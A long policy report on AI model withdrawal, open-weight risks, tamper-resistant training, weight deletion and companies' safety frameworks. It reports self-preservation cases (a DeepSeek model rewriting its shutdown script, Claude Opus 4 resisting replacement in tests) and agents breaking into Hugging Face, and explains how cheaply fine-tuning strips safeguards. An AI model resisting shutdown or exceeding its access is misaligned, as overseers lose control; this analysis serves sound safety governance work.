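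The maliciously trained versions did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers therefore concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the threshold, even when OpenAI used its own advanced training methods on it. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss-120b or nearly as well.

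The first comparison is strong evidence about what attackers could do at the time, because few of them had OpenAI's skill or equipment. It is weaker evidence about later years, when attackers can apply new training methods and tools to the same weights. OpenAI could repeat the test, but it could not withdraw the model if the result was bad. The second comparison shares a weakness of all marginal-risk tests, which become easier to pass whenever another developer releases a capable model.

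Casper and colleagues know of no leading open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Researchers who test resistance to tampering use different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models, some with special defences.

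### Removing dangerous knowledge from the weights

A classifier that runs alongside an open model gives no protection against a user who doesn't install it, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights. Researchers have tried to add such safeguards after the main training, through refusal training or unlearning, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can usually undo these methods within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

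Some methods are designed to resist such tampering. Their inventors often report that a defence withstood thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attacked them, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Before training, a developer can filter out documents on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with material related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens (words or parts of words).

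That is a large technical improvement, but it adds little to the cost of an attack. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip performing 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about nine hours, which at $3 an hour would cost less than $30. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that thousands of steps might cost tens of dollars. The text may be harder to obtain than the computing power, since 305 million tokens would fill about 2,300 books of 100,000 words each. Nobody has established how much needing this much text would hinder a serious attacker.

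In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined data filtering with repeated adjustments during training that made the model worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore normal performance as after filtering alone. If the price of the $30 attack rose by the same factor, it would still be only about $600, but an attacker might have trouble finding 20 times as much specialised text. The experiment used a small model, with 1 billion weights, and a harmless subject, so the benefit for a leading model is uncertain.

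Filtering has other known failures:

- **The user can supply the missing knowledge.** A model from *Deep Ignorance* that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when it was given a relevant paper or textbook. A model with web search could look for such material itself. It might search less well than one with expert knowledge, but researchers have not directly tested this in large models.
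- **The filter may not work on a particular model.** Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. Developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to tell why results differ.
- **Some dangerous skills are also useful ones.** Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science. It does less against general tendencies such as toxicity, and it isn't clear how anyone could remove the ability to attack software while keeping the ability to defend it.

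Filters also discard harmless material. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many benign documents to catch the dangerous ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents.

Results from October 2026 suggest that filtering could also help with specialised biology models, which developers usually release with open weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers left viral proteins out of the training data of models with between 35 million and 3 billion weights. The models became worse at handling viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models, which is encouraging because a defence that weakened with size would be of little use in the most capable models.

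### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later if no serious problem appears. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Ten days might be enough to discover an obvious jailbreak, but OpenAI and Anthropic took between eight weeks and seven months to recognise some of their incidents that summer.

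The hosted stage is informative only if testers also examine the model without the host's safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters active and in 40% without them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to publish the weights.

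About a week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for hosted service and for open weights. To decide whether to release a model's weights, it will compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. Separate approvals allow for a model that is safe enough to host, where DeepSeek can still correct it, but not safe enough to release. It is too early to know whether DeepSeek will ever refuse to publish a model because of the policy.

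Casper and colleagues also discuss options that fall between hosting a model and publishing it. A developer could give users most of a model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers, so that the model stops working if the developer withdraws those layers. Splitting the model slows it down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. The developer could instead tie the model to approved hardware, which few users have, or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model has.

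### The case for publishing weights

Open weights can help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack with an AI model, but the safeguards on American models hindered this, Fortune reported. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The attacker's data and the login details mentioned in it never left the company. A vetted-access programme might have solved the problem with safeguards, but Hugging Face could only keep the data in-house by running a model on its own machines.

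Researchers also benefit, because they can examine and modify an open model without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available. Much of the work on tamper resistance depends on this access.

Governments and businesses value independence from suppliers. Hugging Face (2026) argues that public institutions can adapt open models to local data and run them on domestic hardware, which makes the institutions less reliant on foreign cloud companies. The Fable 5 suspension gave governments and businesses a practical reason to want this independence.

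Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, asked the US government in a July 2026 letter to leave open-weight models unrestricted, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei did not sign, but in a statement published by Anthropic he opposed a ban and agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. He doubted the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

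The two sides disagree less about whether public weights can be recalled than about how often a recall will be needed. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model is protected against a supplier's bankruptcy, a price rise or a foreign government's order because nobody else can switch that copy off, but nobody else can switch off a terrorist's copy either. This does society little harm if the model is harmless even after malicious fine-tuning, but if the model could help cause a pandemic, no benefit to the hospital would make up for losing the ability to withdraw it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers of the most advanced models to keep control over access.

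### Stolen weights

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer can't recall them, just as it couldn't if it had released them publicly. It can shut down its own service, but legitimate users would then lose access while the stolen copy kept working.

Theft can be worse than an open release in some ways. The developer may not know about the theft, and so may not warn anyone. Defenders and independent researchers get no access to the stolen model, and the developer may never have tested what it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

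Stolen weights are in some ways less dangerous than publicly released ones. A thief who wants to keep an advantage has reason not to share them, and a large model still needs expensive hardware to run. If the thief does publish the weights, the developer can demand their removal as stolen property, a stronger claim than Microsoft had over WizardLM-2. LLaMA's history suggests that such demands would remove the files from well-known sites but not from people who had already downloaded them.

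Because the weights of closed models can be stolen, their developers have reason to take some of the precautions used for open models. They could run a worst-case fine-tuning test to estimate how much harm a theft could do and decide how much to spend on preventing it. Filtering the training data would also help, because its effects are built into the weights a thief would take.

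## Deleting or keeping the weights of a withdrawn model

A developer that switches off a hosted model still has its weights. Anthropic could therefore bring Fable 5 back after 19 days, and OpenAI could isolate the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in for further study. But while the weights exist, someone can steal them or put the model back into use. A developer that considers this risk too great can delete the weights.

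### What deletion removes

Theft is the main danger that deletion removes, and it becomes more likely the longer the developer stores the weights. If a stored model has a 0.5% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of theft over 20 years is nearly 10% (1 − 0.995²⁰).

Deletion also protects against theft by the developer's own staff. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3, its security standard for dangerous models, must protect against. These insiders are people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that a universal jailbreak was a likelier way for large numbers of people to misuse one. That reasoning is weaker for a withdrawn model, because nobody can jailbreak a model that is switched off, so insiders account for more of the remaining risk.

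A stored model can also return to service if the developer changes its mind or a new owner takes over. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API. The company did this because users and researchers valued the model, but restoring a dangerous model would be just as easy technically.

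### What deletion leaves behind

A developer usually has more than one copy of a model's weights to delete. It saves versions during training, compresses the finished model to run it more cheaply and installs it in several data centres. Backup systems may copy any of these automatically. If there are 40 copies and staff have a 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find them all is only about 67%. Cloud partners may hold more copies, which the developer can't erase without their help.

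Deleting a base model disables some of its fine-tuned versions. Some services store a customer's fine-tuning as a small set of extra weights that works only with the base model. Other fine-tuned versions are complete models that keep working after the base model is deleted.

Deleting a withdrawn model's weights does not affect models that other companies trained on its answers. The Chinese developers that trained models on Claude's answers would have kept those models even if Anthropic had later deleted Claude.

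The developer can also train the model again if it keeps the data, code and settings. The new weights would differ, but the model would probably have similar abilities. Destroying these materials too would be a much greater sacrifice, because the developer needs most of them for its next model.

### How anyone could verify a deletion

Nobody can prove that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted. But an auditor can compare the developer's list of copies with its storage and access logs, then check that each copy is gone. This works only if the logs are complete.

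A developer can make deletion easier by encrypting every stored copy of the weights in advance and keeping the key in a tamper-resistant device. Destroying the key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, including forgotten backups, and an auditor can watch the key being destroyed. The auditor still can't rule out a second key or an unencrypted copy. A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone who controlled a server could have saved a readable version.

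The developer can also keep the deleted weights' hash, a short number computed from a file's exact contents. If a suspicious file appears later, the developer can compare hashes to check whether it is an exact copy. This check won't identify a compressed or fine-tuned version, because any change to the file produces a different hash.

These checks aren't conclusive on their own, so a regulator would also have to rely on sworn statements and the threat of punishment for lying.

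### US orders to delete algorithms

The nearest legal precedent comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which has made companies delete algorithms built on data they obtained unlawfully. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, traces it to a 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica. CyberScoop later counted five cases, including one in which Ring, Amazon's camera company, had to delete algorithms derived from customers' videos.

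One of the five concerned Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without letting them turn it off, and had kept photographs it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It agreed to a settlement, which the commission approved 4–0, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

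The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" from the biometric information of Ever's users. The company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could then demand further sworn reports and records within ten days, interview staff who agreed to talk, and send investigators posing as customers. The order was to last at least 20 years, but it didn't require an independent expert to search the company's computers.

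The company kept its ability to recognise faces. It told Biometric Update that in September 2020, months before the order took effect, it had released a new model built without any Ever users' data. In 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had filed the sworn statements on time and that its technology ranked among the best in the world. It had trained that technology on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers abroad.

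This outcome fit the order's purpose. FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted by the World Privacy Forum. The FTC objected to how the company had obtained its data, and a new model trained on other data met that objection. If a model is dangerous because it can help someone make a weapon, an equally capable replacement is just as dangerous, even if its training data was obtained lawfully.

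Sworn statements also suit Everalbum's case better than a safety withdrawal. A company that secretly kept a forbidden product could profit only by using or selling it, which employees or customers might notice. But an executive who didn't know about a forgotten backup of a dangerous model might honestly swear that every copy was gone, and the backup could sit unnoticed until a thief found it.

The case also has limited legal weight, because Everalbum gave up its right to challenge the order in court. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) noted that the settlement left open how far a deletion requirement extends to derived models. This would matter if a developer had used a language model's answers to train its successor.

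The FTC has applied the remedy even where algorithms were not the main concern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) describes a settlement over Kurbo, a diet app for children, that required the deletion of any models built on improperly obtained data. Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that the remedy has expanded well beyond its origins. None of the FTC orders described here required a company to delete a model because its capabilities were too dangerous.

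### Anthropic's promises to delete and to preserve

Anthropic once promised to delete weights for that reason. Under its 2025 policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds had to have security strong enough to stop most thieves, including criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not governments that specifically targeted the company. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard immediately, it would look for an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If no such measure was adequate, it would "delete model weights".

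Anthropic also promised not to train an equally capable model until it met the security standard. Without that promise, it could have deleted one vulnerable model and created another. The deletion clause set no deadline and did not mention backups or verification. Anthropic expected to rarely need such restrictions.

On 4 November 2025, while that policy was still in force, Anthropic made a promise that pointed the other way. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) pledged to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons:

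- **Users' attachment.** Some people find a particular model especially useful or appealing, even after a more capable one replaces it.
- **Research.** Scientists can still learn from old models, particularly by comparing them with new ones.
- **Behaviour when facing replacement.** In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline and replaced. It preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the test left it no other option.
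- **The model's possible interests.** Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic called this its most speculative reason.

Research is the strongest of these reasons for keeping a dangerous model, because it doesn't require the model to return to service. Keeping the weights does little for users if they can't use the model. A promise to preserve weights could make models less likely to resist replacement, but only if they have information about it. Anthropic cited no experiment showing that such a promise has this effect.

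Storing a model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which would cost about $40 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. Keeping them secure costs far more. Anthropic expected its 2025 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security, though those employees would protect all its models.

Anthropic could keep both promises as long as it could protect its weights, because the deletion clause would not apply. If it had failed to protect a released model's weights, it would have had to break one of the promises, since the November pledge had no exceptions. In January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants its models to have, added an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete. That exception might have covered a dangerous model whose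 weights Anthropic couldn't protect, but the company did not say so.

The potential conflict lasted 16 weeks. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that had no deletion clause, and the July version has none either. In the changelog, Anthropic describes the February update as a comprehensive rewrite but does not mention deletion. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also stopped promising security strong enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing the weights, and now only recommends such security for the whole industry. Anthropic is therefore committed to keeping the weights of future models indefinitely, without a firm commitment to protect them from the most capable attackers.

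It is also unclear who would look after the weights if Anthropic closed. Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the company arrange for others to keep them until they are safe to release. In its constitution, Anthropic now promises only to try to find a way to preserve them. A plan matters most for a dangerous model, because a bankruptcy administrator might otherwise offer the weights to the highest bidder.

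### The case for secure storage

A developer that deletes a model right after an incident loses the best way to find out what went wrong. Logs record what the model did on one occasion, but investigators have to run it again to learn how often it would do the same thing. Anthropic needed the weights of Mythos 5 for the simulated runs that revealed its recklessness. Staff also need the original model to test whether a repair works and to compare the original with a successor that may have the same fault.

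Keeping the weights can also help after a theft. The developer can test the stolen model's capabilities and warn likely targets. It can also compare the original weights with models that appear online to identify altered copies, which a hash can't do.

Courts and regulators may want a withdrawn model as evidence. International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported in October that the FTC had sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages after a series of safety incidents. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing it of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. In such a case, experts might want to test the exact version that a person used. A company that deleted that version during the lawsuit could face penalties for destroying evidence.

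The Everalbum order let the company keep material it would otherwise have had to delete if a government agency requested it or the law required it as evidence. The company had to describe what it was keeping and why, then delete it and submit another sworn statement within 30 days after the obligation ended. A developer could treat a dangerous model the same way.

To store the weights securely, the developer moves one encrypted copy to an isolated network and deletes the others. It can divide the key among five people so that three of them must cooperate to use it, which prevents a single bribed employee from running the model. Investigators work inside the isolated network and take out only their results. The network needs enough computing power to run the model, so the developer can't just keep the weights on a hard drive in a vault while the investigation continues.

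| | Switched off, with ordinary storage | One copy in isolated storage | All known copies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Possible through the developer's normal network | Much harder | Possible only if someone missed a copy |
| Misuse by staff | Possible for one person with access | Requires several people to cooperate | Possible only if someone missed a copy |
| Return to service | Quick | Possible after the key holders agree | Requires retraining |
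| Investigation | Can rerun the model | Can rerun the model, more slowly | Must rely on records |

The developer could store the model until the investigation and any court cases end, then delete it if nobody still has a good reason to use it. At the 0.5% annual risk assumed earlier, two years of storage would carry about a 1% chance of theft, compared with nearly 10% over 20 years. Anthropic could delete a released model only by treating the case as extreme.

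Deleting the weights immediately makes the most sense when thieves are already inside the network and the developer can't isolate the weights in time. Even then, the developer should first save the logs and a hash of the weights, which would reveal little about how to rebuild the model.

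## What developers' safety frameworks promise

Anthropic's promise to delete weights was one step in its fallback plan for models that lacked the required safeguards. Few other developers with published safety frameworks explain what they would do with a dangerous model that people are already using.

### How many frameworks cover a released model

In the passages METR collected from twelve safety frameworks in December 2025, only Anthropic firmly promised to take a model out of service if milder measures could not make it safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026.

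A few of the other companies came close. xAI reserved the right to shut a system down but did not promise to do so. OpenAI, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, used wording broad enough to cover a released model in some circumstances. Google DeepMind allowed for updating its safeguards after release. Meta, Amazon, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the South Korean internet company Naver and the AI developers Magic and Cohere promised no more than new tests, monitoring or repairs after release.

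METR published only excerpts, and companies often revise their frameworks, so this count could be missing a clause. The table gives the wording as of December 2025, plus Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

| Framework | What the company would do | Does this cover a released model? | Checks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | "de-deploy the model and replace it" | Yes | Full assessment after large or accumulated improvements |
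| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "strongly consider pausing" deployment | At the company's discretion | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Consider "alternative deployment conditions" or more safeguards | If OpenAI changes the model or how it offers it | New review after significant changes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Update the safeguards and the case that the model is safe | Yes, but with no step beyond an update | Monitoring |
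| Meta | "Do not release" | No | Tests before release allow for attackers' tools |
| Microsoft | "pause development and deployment" | Unclear | Monitoring for abuse; reports from staff and customers |
| Amazon | "will not deploy" | No | New tests before major updates |
| xAI | "may" shut the system down | Yes, but optional | No timetable, by METR's count |
| NVIDIA | "pause development when necessary" | No | No timetable, by METR's count |
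| G42 | "deployment must be restricted" | Probably | Monitoring of more capable models |
| Naver | Systems "should not be deployed" | No | "continuous monitoring" |
| Magic | "delaying or pausing development" | No | Possible monitoring of answers |
| Cohere | No condition for halting, by METR's count | No | Classifiers and human review of answers |

Much of the uncertainty comes from the word "deployment". Microsoft would pause deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. That could mean switching a model off for existing customers, or only not launching new ones. Adding "including models already released" would make clear that the pause covers models customers already use.

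OpenAI's and Amazon's promises to retest models also don't cover cases where users make a model more capable with better scaffolding. OpenAI reviews a model when it significantly changes how it offers the model, for example by enabling fine-tuning, or when an update raises the model's capabilities unexpectedly. Amazon retests a model before its own major updates.

Google DeepMind releases a model only if it has an adequate safety case, a structured argument that the model's risk is acceptable. Staff may revise this argument based on monitoring after release, and a governance body then reviews any important change. The excerpts don't explain what happens if the revised argument fails. Withdrawing the model would be consistent with the company's condition for release, but Google DeepMind does not promise to do so.

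Few of the excerpts name the person who would decide. At OpenAI, a group of safety advisers makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Anthropic gives the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. None of the provisions in the table sets a deadline for acting on a released model.

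The frameworks' provisions on open weights apply mainly before publication. OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new review. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. Neither provision covers what the company would do if it discovered a danger after people had downloaded the model.

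xAI gives unusually precise conditions. To deploy a system, it requires the system to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The numbers make the rule easy to check, but they don't make it strict. If a system answered 5% of restricted questions, someone who asked 20 unrelated ones would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

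### Anthropic's provision from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic wrote its original policy mainly for models it had not yet built. Anthropic (2023) noted in version 1.0 that the new commitments did not change current uses of Claude. The central promise was to pause training or delay new models whenever the company's ability to build them got ahead of its safety work.

Under Version 1.0, if Anthropic learned that testers had underestimated a released model's abilities, it would also stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The company expected that it would rarely need to withdraw a model, because its tests were supposed to leave a margin below the threshold. Part of that margin came from counting a model as dangerous if further training and better tools, costing less than 1% of the original training, could make it dangerous.

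Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, from May 2025, included a sequence of steps to follow if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards (the company's protections for dangerous models) and Anthropic could not put them in place immediately.

1. **Interim measures.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve substitutes that were quicker to implement but gave the same assurance. Anthropic might block some answers, send questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model, or make its monitoring more sensitive.
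2. **Replacement.** If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold.
3. **Return.** The withdrawn model could come back once Anthropic was able to meet the standard.

If several interim measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. The two executives also had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy.

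In the policy, Anthropic also promised to run exercises and to write procedures for severe jailbreaks, including procedures for restricting access in an emergency it could not otherwise control. This was useful because a company that has never rehearsed a withdrawal may not know which partners to call in an emergency.

Besides having no deadline, the sequence applied only to models without ASL-3 safeguards. The policy also set higher thresholds that called for protections beyond ASL-3, but it had no equivalent sequence for a released model that crossed one of them.

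Replacement also depended on having a weaker model ready. That is easy when only the newest model is above the threshold. After several generations, every model still on sale may be above it, in which case the company would have to bring back a retired model that few customers' programs worked with.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Under version 3.4, from July, Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If a Risk Report reveals an unacceptable risk from a released model, the policy doesn't prescribe a response, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do. The governance section no longer includes the promise to run emergency exercises, though Anthropic may still run them.

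Some firm commitments to delay development and deployment remain, but they apply only to highly capable models and depend on competitors' actions. For other cases, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It added its freedom to pause to the text in April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), the new wording only clarified a freedom the company already had under version 3.0.

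### The reasons for the rewrite and the replies

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to keep what had worked in the policy and make its decisions more transparent. Another reason, given in the policy itself, is that the total danger from AI depends on many companies. If a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

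Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for the safety of their most capable models, but does not promise to meet that standard alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned in it that key promises might change if competitors didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pause even if no other company did, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

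In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He described flexibility as the new version's basic design principle, so he gave less weight than usual to its exact wording.

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, but having the right to revise a promise doesn't make up for the loss to people who relied on it. Someone who joined the company because of the 2025 policy could reasonably have expected Anthropic to improve the details but keep the step of taking a dangerous model off the market.

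### Outside assessments of the frameworks

METR's comparison records which of nine common elements each framework contains and quotes the relevant passages, without grading them. All twelve companies describe safeguards, some form of accountability and a way to update the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine state when they will run tests. Only seven describe efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities, although any test that triggers a fallback provision would depend on such efforts.

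Counting companies this way can make their promises look more alike than they are. METR includes xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment plans, citing xAI's two numerical limits. Those limits define when a system is acceptable, but the quoted passages don't cover what xAI would do if a released system later exceeded them. METR also gives Microsoft's general promise to pause the same mark as the detailed sequence of steps in Anthropic's 2025 policy.

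Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, based largely on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. The gap between 18% and 51% is more telling because it shows how far the median company falls short of what its competitors have already put in writing.

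That gap is widest for governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median is 20%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven companies scored zero on the role of internal auditors. The people who would have to withdraw a model are usually also responsible for its revenue, so without an independent risk officer or auditor, a company may have nobody whose job is to argue for withdrawal.

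The researchers also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing their most important actions. Some promises had weakened over time without a published explanation. Anthropic does publish a record of its changes, so outsiders can tell when it removed its fallback provision.

The scores are limited evidence of what companies would do in an emergency. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that grading involves judgement, that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that a company's documents may not reflect its practice. The 34% score is for an Anthropic policy that predates the rewrite. Neither METR's count nor the overall scores measure fallback provisions separately, so a company could do well without one. Stelling and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators,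 as a broader assessment.

### Why fallback provisions are rare or vague

A developer that publishes a promise to withdraw a model can lose sales before it has to keep that promise. A hospital choosing between two similar models might prefer the supplier that hasn't listed the circumstances in which it would switch its model off, even though the risk to the hospital could be the same with either. A developer that writes a clear provision is therefore at a disadvantage until its competitors do the same or customers start asking for one.

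Uncertain measurements are another reason. A rule that forces a company to act when a model crosses a threshold is hard to apply if nobody can tell whether the model has crossed it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed judgements "more subjective than we would like". The old policy treated any danger Anthropic could not rule out as real, so less informative tests could eventually have forced the company to withdraw harmless models.

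Lawyers may also prefer vague wording. Because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, a precise promise creates a legal risk that wording such as "we may consider" does not. The fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, but a proven violation could help customers or victims who sue. Anthropic puts some of its legal obligations in separate documents, so it isn't clear which promises in its main policy a regulator could enforce.

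Finally, developers expect earlier precautions to work. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it should rarely need stronger restrictions because interim protections were available. If testers missed a dangerous ability in 10% of models, safeguards failed in 10% of those cases, and repairs failed in 10% of those, one model in a thousand would need to be withdrawn. If twelve companies each released five models a year, the chance that at least one model would need to be withdrawn in a year would be about 6%.

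The calculation assumes that each precaution works just as well after an earlier one has failed, which is unlikely. A developer designs safeguards for the abilities it knows about, so its safeguards against an ability it missed are often weak. If the safeguards and the repairs each failed half the time after a missed ability, one model in 40 would need withdrawing, and the chance of at least one case a year would rise to about 78%. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer that is confident in each precaution still needs a last resort.

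### Is flexible wording more honest?

Williams and Freund argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They leave open whether Anthropic's change will do more good than harm, because that depends on how the company applies the new policy and how others react.

Their argument is persuasive for a promise to stop developing AI even if competitors continue. If Anthropic would have kept training whenever its competitors did, its old promise gave governments and the public false comfort. They might have put less effort into regulation because they believed the company would restrain itself.

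Anthropic's stated reason for the rewrite is the danger of falling behind while others advance. That argument is weaker for withdrawing one released model, because a company that replaces a model with its predecessor can continue its research. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 19 days, it could still sell Opus 4.8. A longer withdrawal would cost more, and some customers might never return, but the company could plausibly keep a promise to withdraw a model. In the introduction to the new policy, Anthropic gives no separate reason for removing that promise.

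Flexible wording also makes a failure harder to see. In 2024, when its policy still required tests every three months, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", the round would not have counted as late. An outside party still reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments, but the policy has no set steps for dealing with a dangerous released model, so the reviewer has little to check on this point.

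A company can act cautiously even when no rule requires it to. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is evidence that Anthropic will choose caution at some commercial cost. But the pause applied to new models, which no customer depended on yet.

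The pause also shows how little outsiders can predict when decisions are left to a developer's discretion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not state what evidence would convince him of this. He described the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

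A developer may be unable to say in advance whether it will withdraw a model, since that depends on the danger and on who relies on the model. It can still promise to restrict the dangerous ability within a day, reach a decision within a week and publish its reasons. It can keep such promises even when the evidence is poor, and outsiders can check whether it did.

### What a complete provision would contain

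Most of the necessary parts already exist, but in different frameworks or in versions that companies have replaced.

| Part of the provision | What it should settle | Closest existing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What evidence starts the process, including improvements made by users | Anthropic (2025) assumed a threshold was crossed if it could not show otherwise |
| First response | Which abilities the company restricts, and how soon | Anthropic (2025) listed interim measures but no deadline |
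| Last resort | When the company switches the model off, and what replaces it | Anthropic (2025) promised a model below the threshold |
| Decision | Who decides, and who acts if that person is unavailable | OpenAI names the chief executive or a deputy |
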